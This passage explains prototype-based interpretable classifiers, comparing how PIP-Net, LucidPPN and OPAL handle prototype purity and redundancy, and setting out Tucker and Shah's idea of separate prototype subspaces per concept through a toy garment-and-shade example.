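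Real models have shown the patterns in the second and third rows. In the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated within each image, yet they often covered different body parts in different images. When Pach and colleagues trained LucidPPN without help from PDiscoNet, the prototypes of a class all focused on the same body part, so they were redundant even though each could have had high part purity.

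Diversity may still reduce mixing indirectly. If five prototypes all show the head, the rest have to cover everything else, and some concepts may have to share a prototype. Removing duplicates frees prototypes for those concepts. But a rule against similar prototypes can also split one concept unnecessarily. OPAL doesn't share prototypes between classes, so if two species have the same red head, the model needs a separate, perpendicular prototype for each. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive when features recur across classes.

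### Separate prototype sets for separate concepts

If a dataset has labels for several concepts, each concept can have its own set of prototypes, as Tucker and Shah (2022) propose in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*. Each set defines a subspace, which is a group of directions in the latent space, and the model classifies an input separately within each subspace. Designers can make two subspaces perpendicular if the concepts should be independent, or parallel if one concept is a finer division of the other, such as species within families.

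Suppose that each latent vector has two numbers and that clothes have labels for garment and shade. The garment prototypes lie along the first direction, with shirts at 0 and dresses at 1, and the shade prototypes lie along the second, with pale at 0 and dark at 1. A dark shirt encoded as (0.1, 0.9) is then nearest to "shirt" in the garment set and to "dark" in the shade set. With a single set, the model would need four prototypes to represent every combination, or pale and dark shirts would have to share one.

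This makes the intended meaning of each set much clearer. It also addresses the red-head problem directly, since colour and body part could have separate sets. But someone has to choose the concepts and label the data, and the labels limit how specific the prototypes become. If the garment labels group shirts and coats together as "tops", one garment prototype could still cover both, even if the model separates garment from shade well.
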